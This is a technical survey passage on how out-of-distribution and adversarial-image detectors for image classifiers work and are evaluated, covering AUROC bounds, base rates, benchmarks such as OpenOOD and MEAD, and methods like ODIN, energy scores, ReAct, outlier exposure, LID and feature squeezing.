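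A mistake in swapping the classes can show up in the AUPR. Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, tested an ordinary classifier of clothing pictures on random noise and reported an AUROC of 99.2%, an AUPR-In of 99.5% and an AUPR-Out of 30.7%. A detector that separates the two kinds of image so well should have a high AUPR whichever class is positive. The worst possible detector ranks every positive image last. If the test has equal numbers of each kind, that detector's precision at recall r is r/(1 + r), and the area under the curve is 1 − ln 2, or 30.7%, the same as the reported AUPR-Out. Alemi, Fischer and Dillon probably swapped the positive class without reversing the score.

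### Checking a reported AUROC

A reader can test whether a published AUROC is consistent with a published pair of error rates. A ROC curve never falls as the FPR rises. If it passes through the point (FPR, TPR), it is at least as high as the TPR everywhere to the right of that point, a stretch of width 1 − FPR. The area is therefore at least that of a rectangle:

AUROC ≥ TPR × (1 − FPR).

A detector that catches 90% of attacks with 5% false alarms must have an AUROC of at least 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, which is the true positive rate (TPR) times one minus the false positive rate (FPR). A paper that reports these rates with an AUROC of 0.80 contains an error or combines results from different tests. The check works even when the paper does not say which images are positive, because swapping the classes turns the point (FPR, TPR) into (1 − TPR, 1 − FPR) and leaves the product unchanged. If a paper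 reports FPR95, the minimum AUROC is 0.95 × (1 − FPR95).

The area also has a maximum. The curve is no higher than the TPR to the left of the point and no higher than 1 to the right, so the area is at most 1 − FPR × (1 − TPR), which is 0.995 in the example. Any AUROC between 0.855 and 0.995 would fit the same pair of rates.

An AUROC is therefore a poor guide to how a detector performs at any particular threshold. Liang and colleagues tested the softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel on a CIFAR-100 network, with Gaussian noise as the OOD images. The AUROC was 84.3%, but at the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, the detector also accepted 99.2% of the noise. The network was less confident about the noise than about most CIFAR-100 images, but more confident about nearly all of it than about the 5% of CIFAR-100 images with the lowest confidence.

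### When attacks are rare

Test sets often contain equal numbers of clean and attacked images, whereas most systems in use would receive far fewer attacks. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack and the detector catches 90% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate. Among 10,000 inputs, it raises

9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500 false alarms and 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 correct ones.

Fewer than 1 in 500 alarms is real. On a balanced test set, the same detector's precision would be 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or 95%. For half of its alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

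Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that researchers in the field still do not take it into account. Most of the machine-learning detectors in that review had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000.

Some designers of image detectors have set their thresholds with this in mind. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) uses only clean images to choose a threshold that at most 5% of them exceed, because most real inputs are benign. *NeuroTrace* (2026) reports the TPR at an FPR of 1%, and *VoteAlign* (2026) aims for an FPR of 0.1%. At 0.1%, the example above would produce about 11 false alarms for each hit.

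Measuring a false alarm rate as low as 0.1% takes many clean images. At that rate, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would give about 10 false alarms, and chance alone would typically move that count by about 3. *VoteAlign* sets its threshold with 50,000 clean ImageNet images and tests it on 100,000 others, where the same rate means about 100 false alarms, give or take 10.

### Robust accuracy with detection

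Unlike these measures, robust accuracy with detection evaluates the classifier and detector as one system. It is the share of test images that the system accepts and labels correctly when they are clean, and either rejects or labels correctly under every attack within the budget. Tramèr, whose theorem about detection and classification depends on this quantity, shows how to bound it using figures that papers already publish.

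An image can fail in three ways: the detector may reject the clean version, the classifier may mislabel the clean version, or an attacked version may get past the detector with a wrong label. The share of images that fail in at least one way cannot exceed the sum of the three shares, so

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − FPR − FNR − clean error.

For a classifier with 95% clean accuracy and a detector with a 5% false alarm rate and a 90% catch rate, this gives 100 − 5 − 10 − 5 = 80%. The true figure may be higher, because the formula subtracts an image twice if, for example, the classifier mislabels it and the detector also rejects it.

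The guarantee requires a miss rate (FNR) that holds against the strongest possible attack, so a 90% catch rate on PGD images, which tests only one attack, is not enough. Tramèr applied the formula to a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, whose classifier had 95% clean accuracy. They reported a false alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of at most 19% under adaptive attacks with an L2 budget of 4. The formula then implies a robust accuracy of at least 56% at half that budget, where the best classifier without a detector reached only 10%. Tramèr takes this gap as a reason to doubt that the attacks were strong enough.

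Tramèr left out detectors whose papers reported only an AUROC, because no useful bound follows from it. Suppose that 10% of clean images score higher than every attacked image and the other 90% score lower. The AUROC is then 90%. An operator who can tolerate 5% false alarms has to set the threshold above the scores of all the attacked images, so the detector catches none of them. The formula gives 100 − 5 − 100 − 5, which is below zero and so guarantees nothing.

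An AUROC limits how high FPR + FNR can be at the best threshold. If the sum were at least S at every threshold, the AUROC could be no more than 1 − S²/2. An AUROC of 90% therefore means that the two rates add up to at most 45% at some threshold. With 5% clean error, that would guarantee a robust accuracy of only 50%, and the AUROC does not show which threshold achieves it or how many false alarms result. Some papers still report only AUROCs for detecting adversarial images. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) gives AUROCs of 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack, 0.888 for Square and 0.880 for FGSM on a CIFAR-10 network, but no error rates.

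### Choices that change the result

Two laboratories could test the same detector against the same attack and report different results. One reason is that researchers differ in how they treat failed attacks, which are altered images that the classifier still labels correctly. *Feature Squeezing* reports its detection rate on successful attacks only. It puts failed attacks in a separate group because flagging them can give early warning of an attacker. Granese and colleagues discard failed attacks. *GIT* groups them with the correctly classified images, so flagging one counts as a mistake.

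How failed attacks are counted matters most when there are many of them. Suppose an attack alters 1,000 images and fools the classifier on 800. The detector flags 720 of those 800 and 40 of the 200 failures. Its catch rate is 90% if the failures are excluded and 76% if they count as attacks. Suppose the detector also flags 50 of 1,000 clean images, a false alarm rate of 5%. Counting the failures as normal images raises that rate to 7.5% (90 of 1,200).

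Testers also have to decide whether to keep clean images that the classifier mislabels without any attack. Many detectors reject images on which the classifier has low confidence, including many of its ordinary mistakes. If the classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 clean images, and the detector rejects 25 of these along with 25 of the other 950, the false alarm rate is 5% with the mislabelled images and 2.6% without them. Dropping the mislabelled images does not invalidate the bound on robust accuracy, which subtracts the clean error separately, but it makes a detector look better than one tested on every clean image.

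The attack used to train the detector can have the largest effect. Some detectors learn from attacked images, and one trained on PGD images may not recognise images from other attacks. *GIT* trained several detectors on FGSM images alone. On a CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC of one well-known detector, by Lee and colleagues, was 77.5% on FGSM and 45.1% on DeepFool, which is worse than guessing. A detector's results can vary widely even on familiar attacks. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), one of the older detectors used for comparison flags 95.3% of PGD images but only 50.6% of AutoAttack images, although two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are versions of PGD.

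### Catching every attack on an image

An attacker who can choose between attacks will use whichever one the detector misses. MEAD, a test by Granese and colleagues, accounts for this. For each clean image, at a given norm and perturbation budget, it generates several attacked versions and discards those that fail to fool the classifier. The image counts as a true positive only if the detector flags all the remaining versions. A detector that caught each of four attacks 90% of the time, independently, would catch all four on only 66% of images.

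The attacks include FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and Square. MEAD runs the gradient attacks with four losses: the usual cross-entropy, two measures of distance between the clean and attacked predictions (the KL divergence and the Fisher-Rao distance), and Gini impurity, which is high when the classifier is unsure. Maximising cross-entropy pushes an image deep into a wrong class, while maximising Gini impurity leaves it near the boundary between classes.

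In a small experiment with two classes of points on a plane, a detector trained on cross-entropy attacks was 71% accurate on cross-entropy attacks and 62% accurate on Gini attacks. A detector trained on Gini attacks was 87% accurate on Gini attacks but only 63% accurate on cross-entropy attacks.

The main tests used five published detectors. Three learn from attacked images: NSS, which uses natural scene statistics; KD-BU, which uses feature density and the network's uncertainty; and LID, which uses distances between features. Granese and colleagues trained these three on PGD images with an L∞ budget of about 8/255. The other two, feature squeezing and MagNet, need only clean images. The table gives the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 in per cent, averaged over the budgets tested, with attacked images counted as positive. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all values.

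| Detector | L1, cross-entropy only | L1, MEAD | L∞, cross-entropy only | L∞, MEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 75.7 | 81.6 | 40.1 | 62.0 |
| KD-BU | 88.6 | 95.7 | 92.1 | 96.9 |
| LID | 82.1 | 95.4 | 56.8 | 90.8 |
| Feature squeezing | 25.1 | 64.8 | 60.1 | 81.1 |
| MagNet | 93.5 | 93.7 | 44.6 | 46.1 |

Feature squeezing had to reject 25.1% of clean images to catch 95% of the L1 attacks when they used cross-entropy, and 64.8% under MEAD. Its AUROC fell from 92.8% to 75.4%. Average AUROCs under MEAD ranged from 53.0% for KD-BU to 71.8% for NSS. These averages cover the three norms and a fourth group of attacks, which rotate and shift the image and have no norm limit. Training detectors on attacked images gave little general advantage, since feature squeezing and MagNet did about as well without it as LID did with it, and better than KD-BU, which also used it.

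The drops have different causes. Gini attacks alone raised the FPR95 of feature squeezing under the L1 norm to 67.6%, slightly above its MEAD result, so the new loss accounts for that drop and the stricter counting adds nothing. (A single attack can give a higher FPR95 than MEAD because its tally excludes images on which it fails, while MEAD's includes them if another attack succeeds.) For LID, no single loss gave an FPR95 above 83.7%, while the four together gave 95.4%, so the requirement to catch every version caused most of that drop.

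MEAD can still overstate how well a detector works, because none of its attacks uses knowledge of the detector. An adaptive attack, which does use that knowledge, might succeed where all of MEAD's attacks fail.

### Test sets for OOD detectors

OOD tests need no attack, but their results depend on the choice of images. Liang and colleagues cropped or shrank images from TinyImageNet and the scene collections LSUN and iSUN to CIFAR size. Zhang and colleagues leave the shrunken TinyImageNet and LSUN sets out of their benchmark because obvious artefacts make the images trivial to detect.

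Liang and colleagues also chose their detector's settings separately for each OOD set, using 1,000 images held out from that set. In use, nobody could tune a detector on the unknown images it will meet. Zhang and colleagues instead tune detectors on validation images whose classes do not appear in the OOD test sets. They also remove test images that show a known class, such as 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlap with CIFAR-10. Their benchmark splits the OOD sets into near and far:

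| In-distribution set | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For CIFAR-10, the split between near-OOD and far-OOD sets depends on image content. Near-OOD images show objects, such as bottles or apples, in pictures much like those in CIFAR-10. Far-OOD images show digits, textures or scenes, which differ in subject and appearance. ImageNet has so many classes that similarity is hard to define, so Zhang and colleagues call a set "near" if detectors do badly on it. These labels are not stable. In the first version of the benchmark, Yang and colleagues did not place iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in the far group for ImageNet, and the introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine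 Learning* (2026) still lists both as near. A "near-OOD" score for ImageNet is therefore hard to interpret without the names of the sets.

The split matters because detectors that do well on far sets can do badly on near ones. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found that none was best overall. ASH, a detector that prunes a network's features, had the best AUROCs of any post-hoc detector on an ImageNet network, with 95.7% on far sets and 78.2% on near ones. On CIFAR-10, it scored 78.5% on far sets and 75.3% on near ones, while the simple softmax baseline scored 90.7% and 88.0%. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds an "extreme-OOD" group because some detectors fail even on images that bear no resemblance to the training data.

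OpenOOD is still the standard benchmark in 2026, and papers such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) use its test sets. According to *STOOD-X methodology* (2025), AUROC is the main measure on OpenOOD's public leaderboard. Most papers also report FPR95. *RankOOD* (2026), for example, compares its method with 35 others by average AUROC and FPR95 on near-OOD and far-OOD test sets.

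Such averages can combine very different results. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a detector built on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, the detector's FPR95 is 0.0% when the OOD set is MNIST and 37.3% when it is CIFAR-100. With ImageNet as the in-distribution set, its FPR95 is 18.2% on Textures and 60.9% on NINCO.

A benchmark can also hide how hard it is to choose a threshold. When OOD images are the positive class, FPR95 uses a different threshold for every OOD set, whereas a deployed detector has only one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested the detector of Liang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with a single threshold that rejected 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images. It missed 4.3% of the TinyImageNet images, 11.4% of the LSUN images and 50.9% of the SVHN images. When they chose the threshold using CIFAR-100 images instead,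 the detector missed 17.0% of the SVHN images but rejected 19.6% of the CIFAR-10 images.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose an extra measure, AUTC, which averages the areas under the curves of FPR and FNR against the threshold. Detectors do better on AUTC if their error rates stay low over a wide range of thresholds, which AUROC does not measure. Its drawback is that rescaling a detector's scores can change the AUTC even though the ranking of the images stays the same.

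OpenOOD's standard tests count only clean in-distribution images as normal. Zhang and colleagues add a second version, full-spectrum detection, which also counts images of known classes as normal when they are blurred, drawn in another style or collected in a different way. All the methods they tried performed much worse on this version. Neither version includes attacked images. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* that the OOD papers that do test attacks use different settings, so their results are hard to compare. They extended OpenOOD with a common set of attacks and ran 16 post-hoc detectors on it.

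## How out-of-distribution detectors work

Most OOD detectors compute a score from values that an ordinary classifier already produces. Some use the class probabilities, some use the logits, and others alter the features before passing them to the last layer. Other methods train the classifier on example outliers. For every score described here, a high value indicates a normal image.

### Maximum softmax probability

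The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel takes an image's largest class probability as its score:

s(x) = max_c p_c(x).

The classifier already computes its highest class probability, so using it to detect OOD images takes almost no extra computation. The detector only needs OOD images to score lower than images of the known classes, which can happen even when the probabilities are far too high. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave scene photographs an average probability of 72%, which is high for images that belong to none of its classes, but most CIFAR-10 images scored higher, and the AUROC was 95%. The AUROC was only 85% for a handwritten-digit classifier tested with printed letters as the OOD images.

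The same score also separated the CIFAR-10 images that the classifier got right from those it got wrong, with an AUROC of 93%. A rejected image may therefore be out of distribution, such as a street number, or an in-distribution image that the classifier got wrong, such as a cat it labeled a dog. Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured how far the probabilities were from uniform, which is closely related to their entropy, and got similar results.

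### ODIN

Liang and colleagues add two steps to the baseline and call the result ODIN. The first step divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax:

S_c(x; T) = exp(z_c/T) / Σ_k exp(z_k/T).

At T = 1 this is the usual softmax, which gives so many images a top probability near 1 that it barely separates them. At T = 1,000 all K classes get nearly equal probabilities, and the largest is approximately

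(1/K) · (1 + (z_max − z̄)/T),

where z_max is the largest logit and z̄ is the average logit. ODIN then ranks images by how far the top logit exceeds the average. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) likewise attributes ODIN's success to a return from probabilities to logits.

The other step changes the image slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x + η · sign(∇ₓ log S_ŷ(x; T)),

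where ŷ is the predicted class and η is a small step size. This is targeted FGSM with the predicted class as the target, so it makes the classifier more confident in the label it has already chosen. In-distribution images tend to gain more confidence than OOD images, which widens the gap between them. On one CIFAR-10 network, with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the baseline wrongly accepted 34.7% of crops from TinyImageNet and ODIN accepted 4.3%. On another network the improvement was smaller, from 38.9% to 23.4%.

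### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replace the probability with a sum over all the logits. The energy of an image is E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k), and the score is its negative:

s(x) = −E(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k).

This is always slightly above the largest logit. Suppose a classifier with three classes (cat, dog and truck) produces the logits below for an image of a cat and an image of a street number.

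| Image | Logits | Softmax score | ODIN score without the image step, T = 1,000 | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (9, 5, 4) | 0.976 | 0.33433 | 9.02 |
| Street number | (4, −1, −2) | 0.991 | 0.33456 | 4.01 |

The softmax score ranks the street number as the more normal image, because its top logit leads the others by more. Raising the temperature doesn't help here, since the result still depends only on differences between logits. The energy score keeps their overall level and ranks the cat higher. The two scores are related by

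log max_c p_c(x) = z_max + E(x).

In-distribution images tend to have a high top logit and a low energy, so adding the two cancels some of the information that could identify these images.

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and an OOD image from SVHN had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. With thresholds set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, switching from softmax to energy scores reduced the share of OOD images accepted across six datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose by only one point, to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on SVHN and Textures.

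Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of in-distribution images because it raises the logit of the true class. But the cross-entropy loss depends only on differences between logits, so training doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits, which the energy score relies on. This level can also vary between classes for reasons unrelated to the image. *TriScore* (2026) therefore subtracts each class's average logit on in-distribution images before computing the energy.

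### Reshaping the features

A few unusually active units can produce a large logit for an image that shows no known class. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, examined the next-to-last layer of an ImageNet network and found that average activations were nearly uniform across units for in-distribution images. For OOD images they were much more uneven, and some units had very high values. ReAct limits every feature to a maximum c before the last layer computes the logits:

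h̄_i(x) = min(h_i(x), c),  z_c′ = w_c′ · h̄(x) + b_c′,

where c′ is a class. If a unit has an activation of 6 and a weight of 1.5, it adds 9 to a logit; with c = 1, it adds only 1.5. The detector then computes the energy score from the new logits. OOD images lose more evidence than in-distribution images because more of their activation lies above the limit.

Sun and colleagues set the clipping limit c at the 90th percentile of in-distribution activations. With the detection threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, clipping reduced the average share of OOD images accepted across four test sets from 58.4% to 31.4%. The share fell from 55.7% to 20.4% on the plant photographs of iNaturalist, but only from 53.7% to 47.3% on Textures. A limit at the 65th percentile raised the average to 74.6% because it also removed evidence for the known classes. Clipping at the 90th percentile lowered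 classification accuracy by 1.3 points. A system can avoid this loss by using the original features to label the images it accepts.

Later methods reshape the features differently. ASH removes some activations and rescales the rest. According to Lorenz and colleagues, SCALE only rescales activations. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives rules for reshaping features mathematically and finds that different assumptions about the OOD images lead to different rules. A rule that works on one OOD set may therefore help little on another.

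### Training with example outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train the classifier to be unsure about images of no known class. They add a penalty to the usual loss, averaged over a collection of outliers o:

L = average of −log p_y(x) + λ · average of [ −(1/K) Σ_c log p_c(o) ].

The penalty is smallest when all K classes get the same probability. With ten classes, an even spread gives a penalty of 2.30, while a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others gives 4.15. After training, the detector uses the ordinary softmax score.

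For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images, after removing the CIFAR images from it. With OOD images as the positive class, the average FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, even though the OOD test sets differed from the training outliers. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers could also detect emojis. Noisy versions of images were poor training outliers because the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.

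Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to energy, penalizing training images whose energy is too high and outliers whose energy is too low. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the training images from the chosen outliers. Performance on other kinds of OOD image therefore depends on how well that distinction generalizes to them.

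### The shared assumption and how an attack exploits it

These designs all assume that unfamiliar content produces weak or unusual evidence for every known class. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) puts this in terms of probability, stating that if a classifier's uncertainty is well calibrated, its predictions should have higher entropy for OOD inputs than for in-distribution inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018) built a network that predicts word vectors instead of class probabilities, but they also treated a weak output as a sign of an OOD image.

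The assumption can fail even without an attacker. A network that Shalev and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 labelled 56% of the bedroom photographs in an OOD set as "bed", which is a CIFAR-100 class. Those photographs probably did show beds, so strong evidence for that class was reasonable.

An attacker can deliberately break the assumption with an adversarial image. Suppose an attack changes the cat image's logits from (9, 5, 4) to (5, 12, 4). The classifier now labels the image "dog", the softmax score rises from 0.976 to 0.999, and the energy score rises from 9.02 to 12.00. Both detectors rate the attacked image as more normal than the original because they measure the strength of the evidence, and the attack has created strong evidence for the wrong class.

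The gradient shows why fooling the classifier and fooling the energy detector can be nearly the same task:

∇ₓ log Σ_k exp(z_k) = Σ_k p_k ∇ₓz_k.

Once the wrong class t has most of the probability, the gradient of the energy score is almost equal to ∇ₓz_t, so a step that raises the wrong class's logit also raises the energy score. Not every attack raises the energy score. A Carlini-Wagner attack that stops just past the decision boundary might leave logits of (7, 7.1, 4), with a softmax score of 0.51 and an energy score of 7.77, both lower than the clean cat image's. An attack that only widens the gaps between logits can raise the softmax score without raising the energy score.

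### Results on near and far images

The table gives AUROCs in per cent from 2026 papers that use OpenOOD's test sets. *AOE* gives the figures for outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, and for its own newer variant, AOE-Jt. The ResNet-50 results come from *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and those for the detector built on CLIP come from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*.

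| In-distribution set | Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | AOE-Jt | 95.6 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 88.3 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | AOE-Jt | 88.3 | 86.0 |
| ImageNet | Softmax score, ResNet-50 | SSB-hard 72.1; NINCO 80.0 | — |
| ImageNet | SCALE, ResNet-50 | SSB-hard 77.4; NINCO 85.4 | — |
| ImageNet | CLIP-based | NINCO 84.2 | Textures 96.7 |

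Detectors do well on CIFAR-10, but near-OOD images remain difficult for ImageNet classifiers. When set to catch 95% of SSB-hard images, SCALE on the ResNet-50 also rejected 67.7% of ImageNet images, compared with 74.5% for the softmax score. SCALE's advantage also depends on the network. On a DenseNet-121, its AUROC on SSB-hard was 72.8%, compared with 71.1% for the softmax score.

For CIFAR-100, both outlier-trained classifiers detected near-OOD images better than far-OOD images, so near-OOD images are not always harder to detect. One possible reason is that the classifiers' training outliers were more similar to the near-OOD images than to digits or textures.

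A stronger network can improve detection as much as a better score. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports an average AUROC over five OOD sets of 89.4% for the plain softmax score and 92.2% for ReAct, both on a ConvNeXtV2 network. That network was first trained on ImageNet-21k, which has a much larger set of classes, so its training images may have included some of the content that the test treats as unknown.

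*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) introduces a harder benchmark drawn from ImageNet's own validation set. It tested 21 post-hoc detectors on several networks and measured FPR95, the error rate on one kind of image when the detector is right about 95% of the other. The best pairing of detector and network had an FPR95 of 64.4%. Methods that reshape activations or weights did worst as a group, although one of them, ReAct, had made large gains on older test sets. Faulty test images can also raise FPR95, and cleaning 11 popular OOD sets reduced the average from 22.6% to 12.2%.

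### Why no detector can work for every outlier

OOD detection is difficult partly because no detector can work for every OOD source. For any fixed detector, an OOD source could consist entirely of images that the detector accepts. The detector would then miss every OOD image, so its accuracy on an equal mix of in-distribution and OOD images could not exceed 50%. *GradPCA* (2025) states a theorem of this kind, that for every detector and in-distribution source, there is some OOD source that the detector can't distinguish from the in-distribution source better than by guessing.

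In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied whether a learning method could adapt to each OOD detection problem. They call OOD detection learnable if a single method, given only in-distribution training images, approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows, for every pair of in-distribution and OOD sources under consideration. They proved that no method can do this when all pairs are allowed.

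One obstacle to detection is that in-distribution and OOD images can overlap. Suppose half of the images of each kind fall in the same region, and a share α of all test images are OOD. Accepting images in that region as in-distribution misclassifies α/2 of all test images, while rejecting them as OOD misclassifies (1 − α)/2. The better choice depends on α, but the in-distribution training images contain no information about α.

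Even without overlap, a finite training set leaves gaps, and an image in a gap could be a new kind of cat or an outlier. Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap can still be unlearnable if the detector comes from a family of limited complexity, as neural networks of a fixed size usually do. They also found conditions that make it learnable, and their theory supports detection when OOD images differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. They conclude that different situations need different algorithms. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks images rather than its error rate.

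Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result by showing that detection can be unlearnable when in-distribution and OOD images don't overlap, even if the detector can be any function and the required number of training images has no fixed limit. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

Garov and Chaudhuri proved that OOD detection can work when every OOD image lies more than a distance τ from every possible in-distribution image. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training image, because no OOD image can be that close. As the training set grows, the accepted region comes to cover nearly all in-distribution images. They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this sort.

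An adversarial image lies within the attack's perturbation limit, ε, of an in-distribution image, so the two are not separated by more than τ when τ is at least ε. Measuring distance between features instead of pixels does not guarantee this separation either, because an attack can move an image's features into a region that images of another class already occupy.

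## How detectors of adversarial images work

An attack can produce strong evidence for a wrong class, so detectors of adversarial images usually measure a side effect of the attack instead. The altered pixels may contain more fine noise than a normal photograph. The image's features have to cross a class boundary, and they may land where there are few training images. Because the attack changes the image only slightly, the image may also stay close to that boundary, and blurring the image may remove the wrong label. Some designers train a network on attacked images to find a side effect instead of choosing one in advance.

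Aldahdooh and colleagues divide detectors into supervised detectors, which learn from attacked images, and unsupervised detectors, which need only clean images. Of the 34 detectors they summarize, 21 are supervised. In the AUROCs that follow, attacked images are the positive class.

### Training on attacked images

The statistical test in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* distinguished sets of 50 FGSM digits from clean MNIST digits in all 200 trials. The test needed sets of 100 for JSMA, an attack that changes only the few most influential pixels. Grosse and colleagues built a detector into the classifier to judge single images.

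In one experiment, researchers trained an ordinary digit classifier and made adversarial versions of its training images. They then trained a new classifier with an eleventh class, "outlier", on batches that were two-thirds clean digits and one-third adversarial ones, and used the new classifier's own gradients to make new adversarial images to test it. After training on FGSM images with ε = 0.275, it put 99.9% of FGSM images with ε = 0.3 in the outlier class. After training on JSMA images, it put 83.8% of new JSMA images there and classified nearly all the rest as the wrong digit. It also put about 0.5% of clean digits in the outlier class, and accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

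Detection depended heavily on which attack was used to train the classifier. The classifier trained on FGSM caught only 9.6% of JSMA images, while the one trained on JSMA caught 96.6% of FGSM images at ε = 0.275 and 77.2% at ε = 0.1. FGSM changes almost every pixel, but JSMA changed only about 20 per digit, so a network that has learned to recognise noise across the whole image probably finds little of it in a JSMA image.

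The near-perfect FGSM result is also weak evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who knows about the outlier class. An untargeted FGSM step lowers the probability of the true digit without controlling which class replaces it, so it can push the image into the outlier class. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that later optimisation-based attacks defeat their method, and Aldahdooh and colleagues add that it performs badly on CIFAR-10.

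Other designers leave the classifier unchanged and train a separate network to label images as clean or attacked. Metzen and colleagues attach such a network to one of the classifier's inner layers and generate new attacks as it trains. This kind of detector depends on both the classifier and the attack, because different classifiers represent the same image with different activations.

In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tried to move a detector from one classifier to another. Their detector takes features from four stages of the classifier, converts each set into a 128-number vector, and compares the four vectors with a small graph network. They train it on PGD images with an L∞ budget of 8/255. When the classifier changes, they keep the graph network fixed and retrain only the conversion step, along with a small correction that uses the old classifier's vectors for the same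 image as a reference.

In tests on three datasets, with attacks that try to fool the classifier and the detector together, reusing the old detector without adapting it gave an average AUROC of 0.299, which is worse than guessing. GraphRectify reached 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. Its advantage was largest when the detector moved from ResNet18 to MobileNetV2, a different family of network (0.850 against 0.781). With only 1% of the training data, training from scratch worked better (0.789 against 0.764). At its fixed threshold, GraphRectify correctly classified only 70.8% of images as clean or attacked, and it has to run both the old and the new classifier on every image.

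### Features in unusual places

An attack that turns a cat into a "dog" must move the image's features into the dog region, but they may land far from the features of real dogs. Feinman and colleagues measure this with kernel density. For an image x with predicted class c, the density is

K(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp( −‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the training images of class c, and σ sets how quickly the influence of each one fades with distance. A training image at distance σ contributes 0.37 to the sum, and one at distance 3σ contributes 0.0001. A low total therefore indicates that the image is unlike others with the same label.

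Feinman and colleagues combine the density with the model's uncertainty, which they estimate by switching off random units and checking how much the prediction varies. A small classifier trained on clean, noisy and attacked images then uses the two values to decide whether an image is adversarial.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma and colleagues proposed as an alternative, uses the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k from an image's features to its k nearest neighbours:

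LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many directions the data fill around a point. If the four nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID is 1.7. If they lie at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is 8.5, because in a space with many dimensions most neighbours are almost equally far away. Attacked images tend to have a higher LID, since an attack can move features in directions that natural images hardly vary in. The detector computes LID at several layers and, like the density detector, learns from attacked images how to combine the values.

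In the survey by Aldahdooh and colleagues, LID detects more than 90% of attacks on CIFAR-10, based on tests with FGSM, BIM and JSMA. Kernel density detects 80–89% on CIFAR-10 but only 50–69% on SVHN. The survey lists both methods as possible to circumvent. An attacker who knows the statistic can add it to the attack's objective and keep changing the image until its features lie among those of real images of the target class.

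Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, ran such attacks against versions of both detectors that use CLIP features. Kernel density averaged an AUROC of 68.9% on CIFAR-10 and 75.2% on STL-10, another set of object photographs, compared with 65.6% and 64.8% for LID. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, which measures distance to the centre of each class and also serves as an OOD detector, did about as well as kernel density.

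### Labels that change on a simplified copy

Feature squeezing compares the classifier's predictions for an image and a simplified copy, made for example by rounding the pixel values to fewer levels or by smoothing the image. The score for each copy is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, and the detector uses the highest score from several kinds of simplification.

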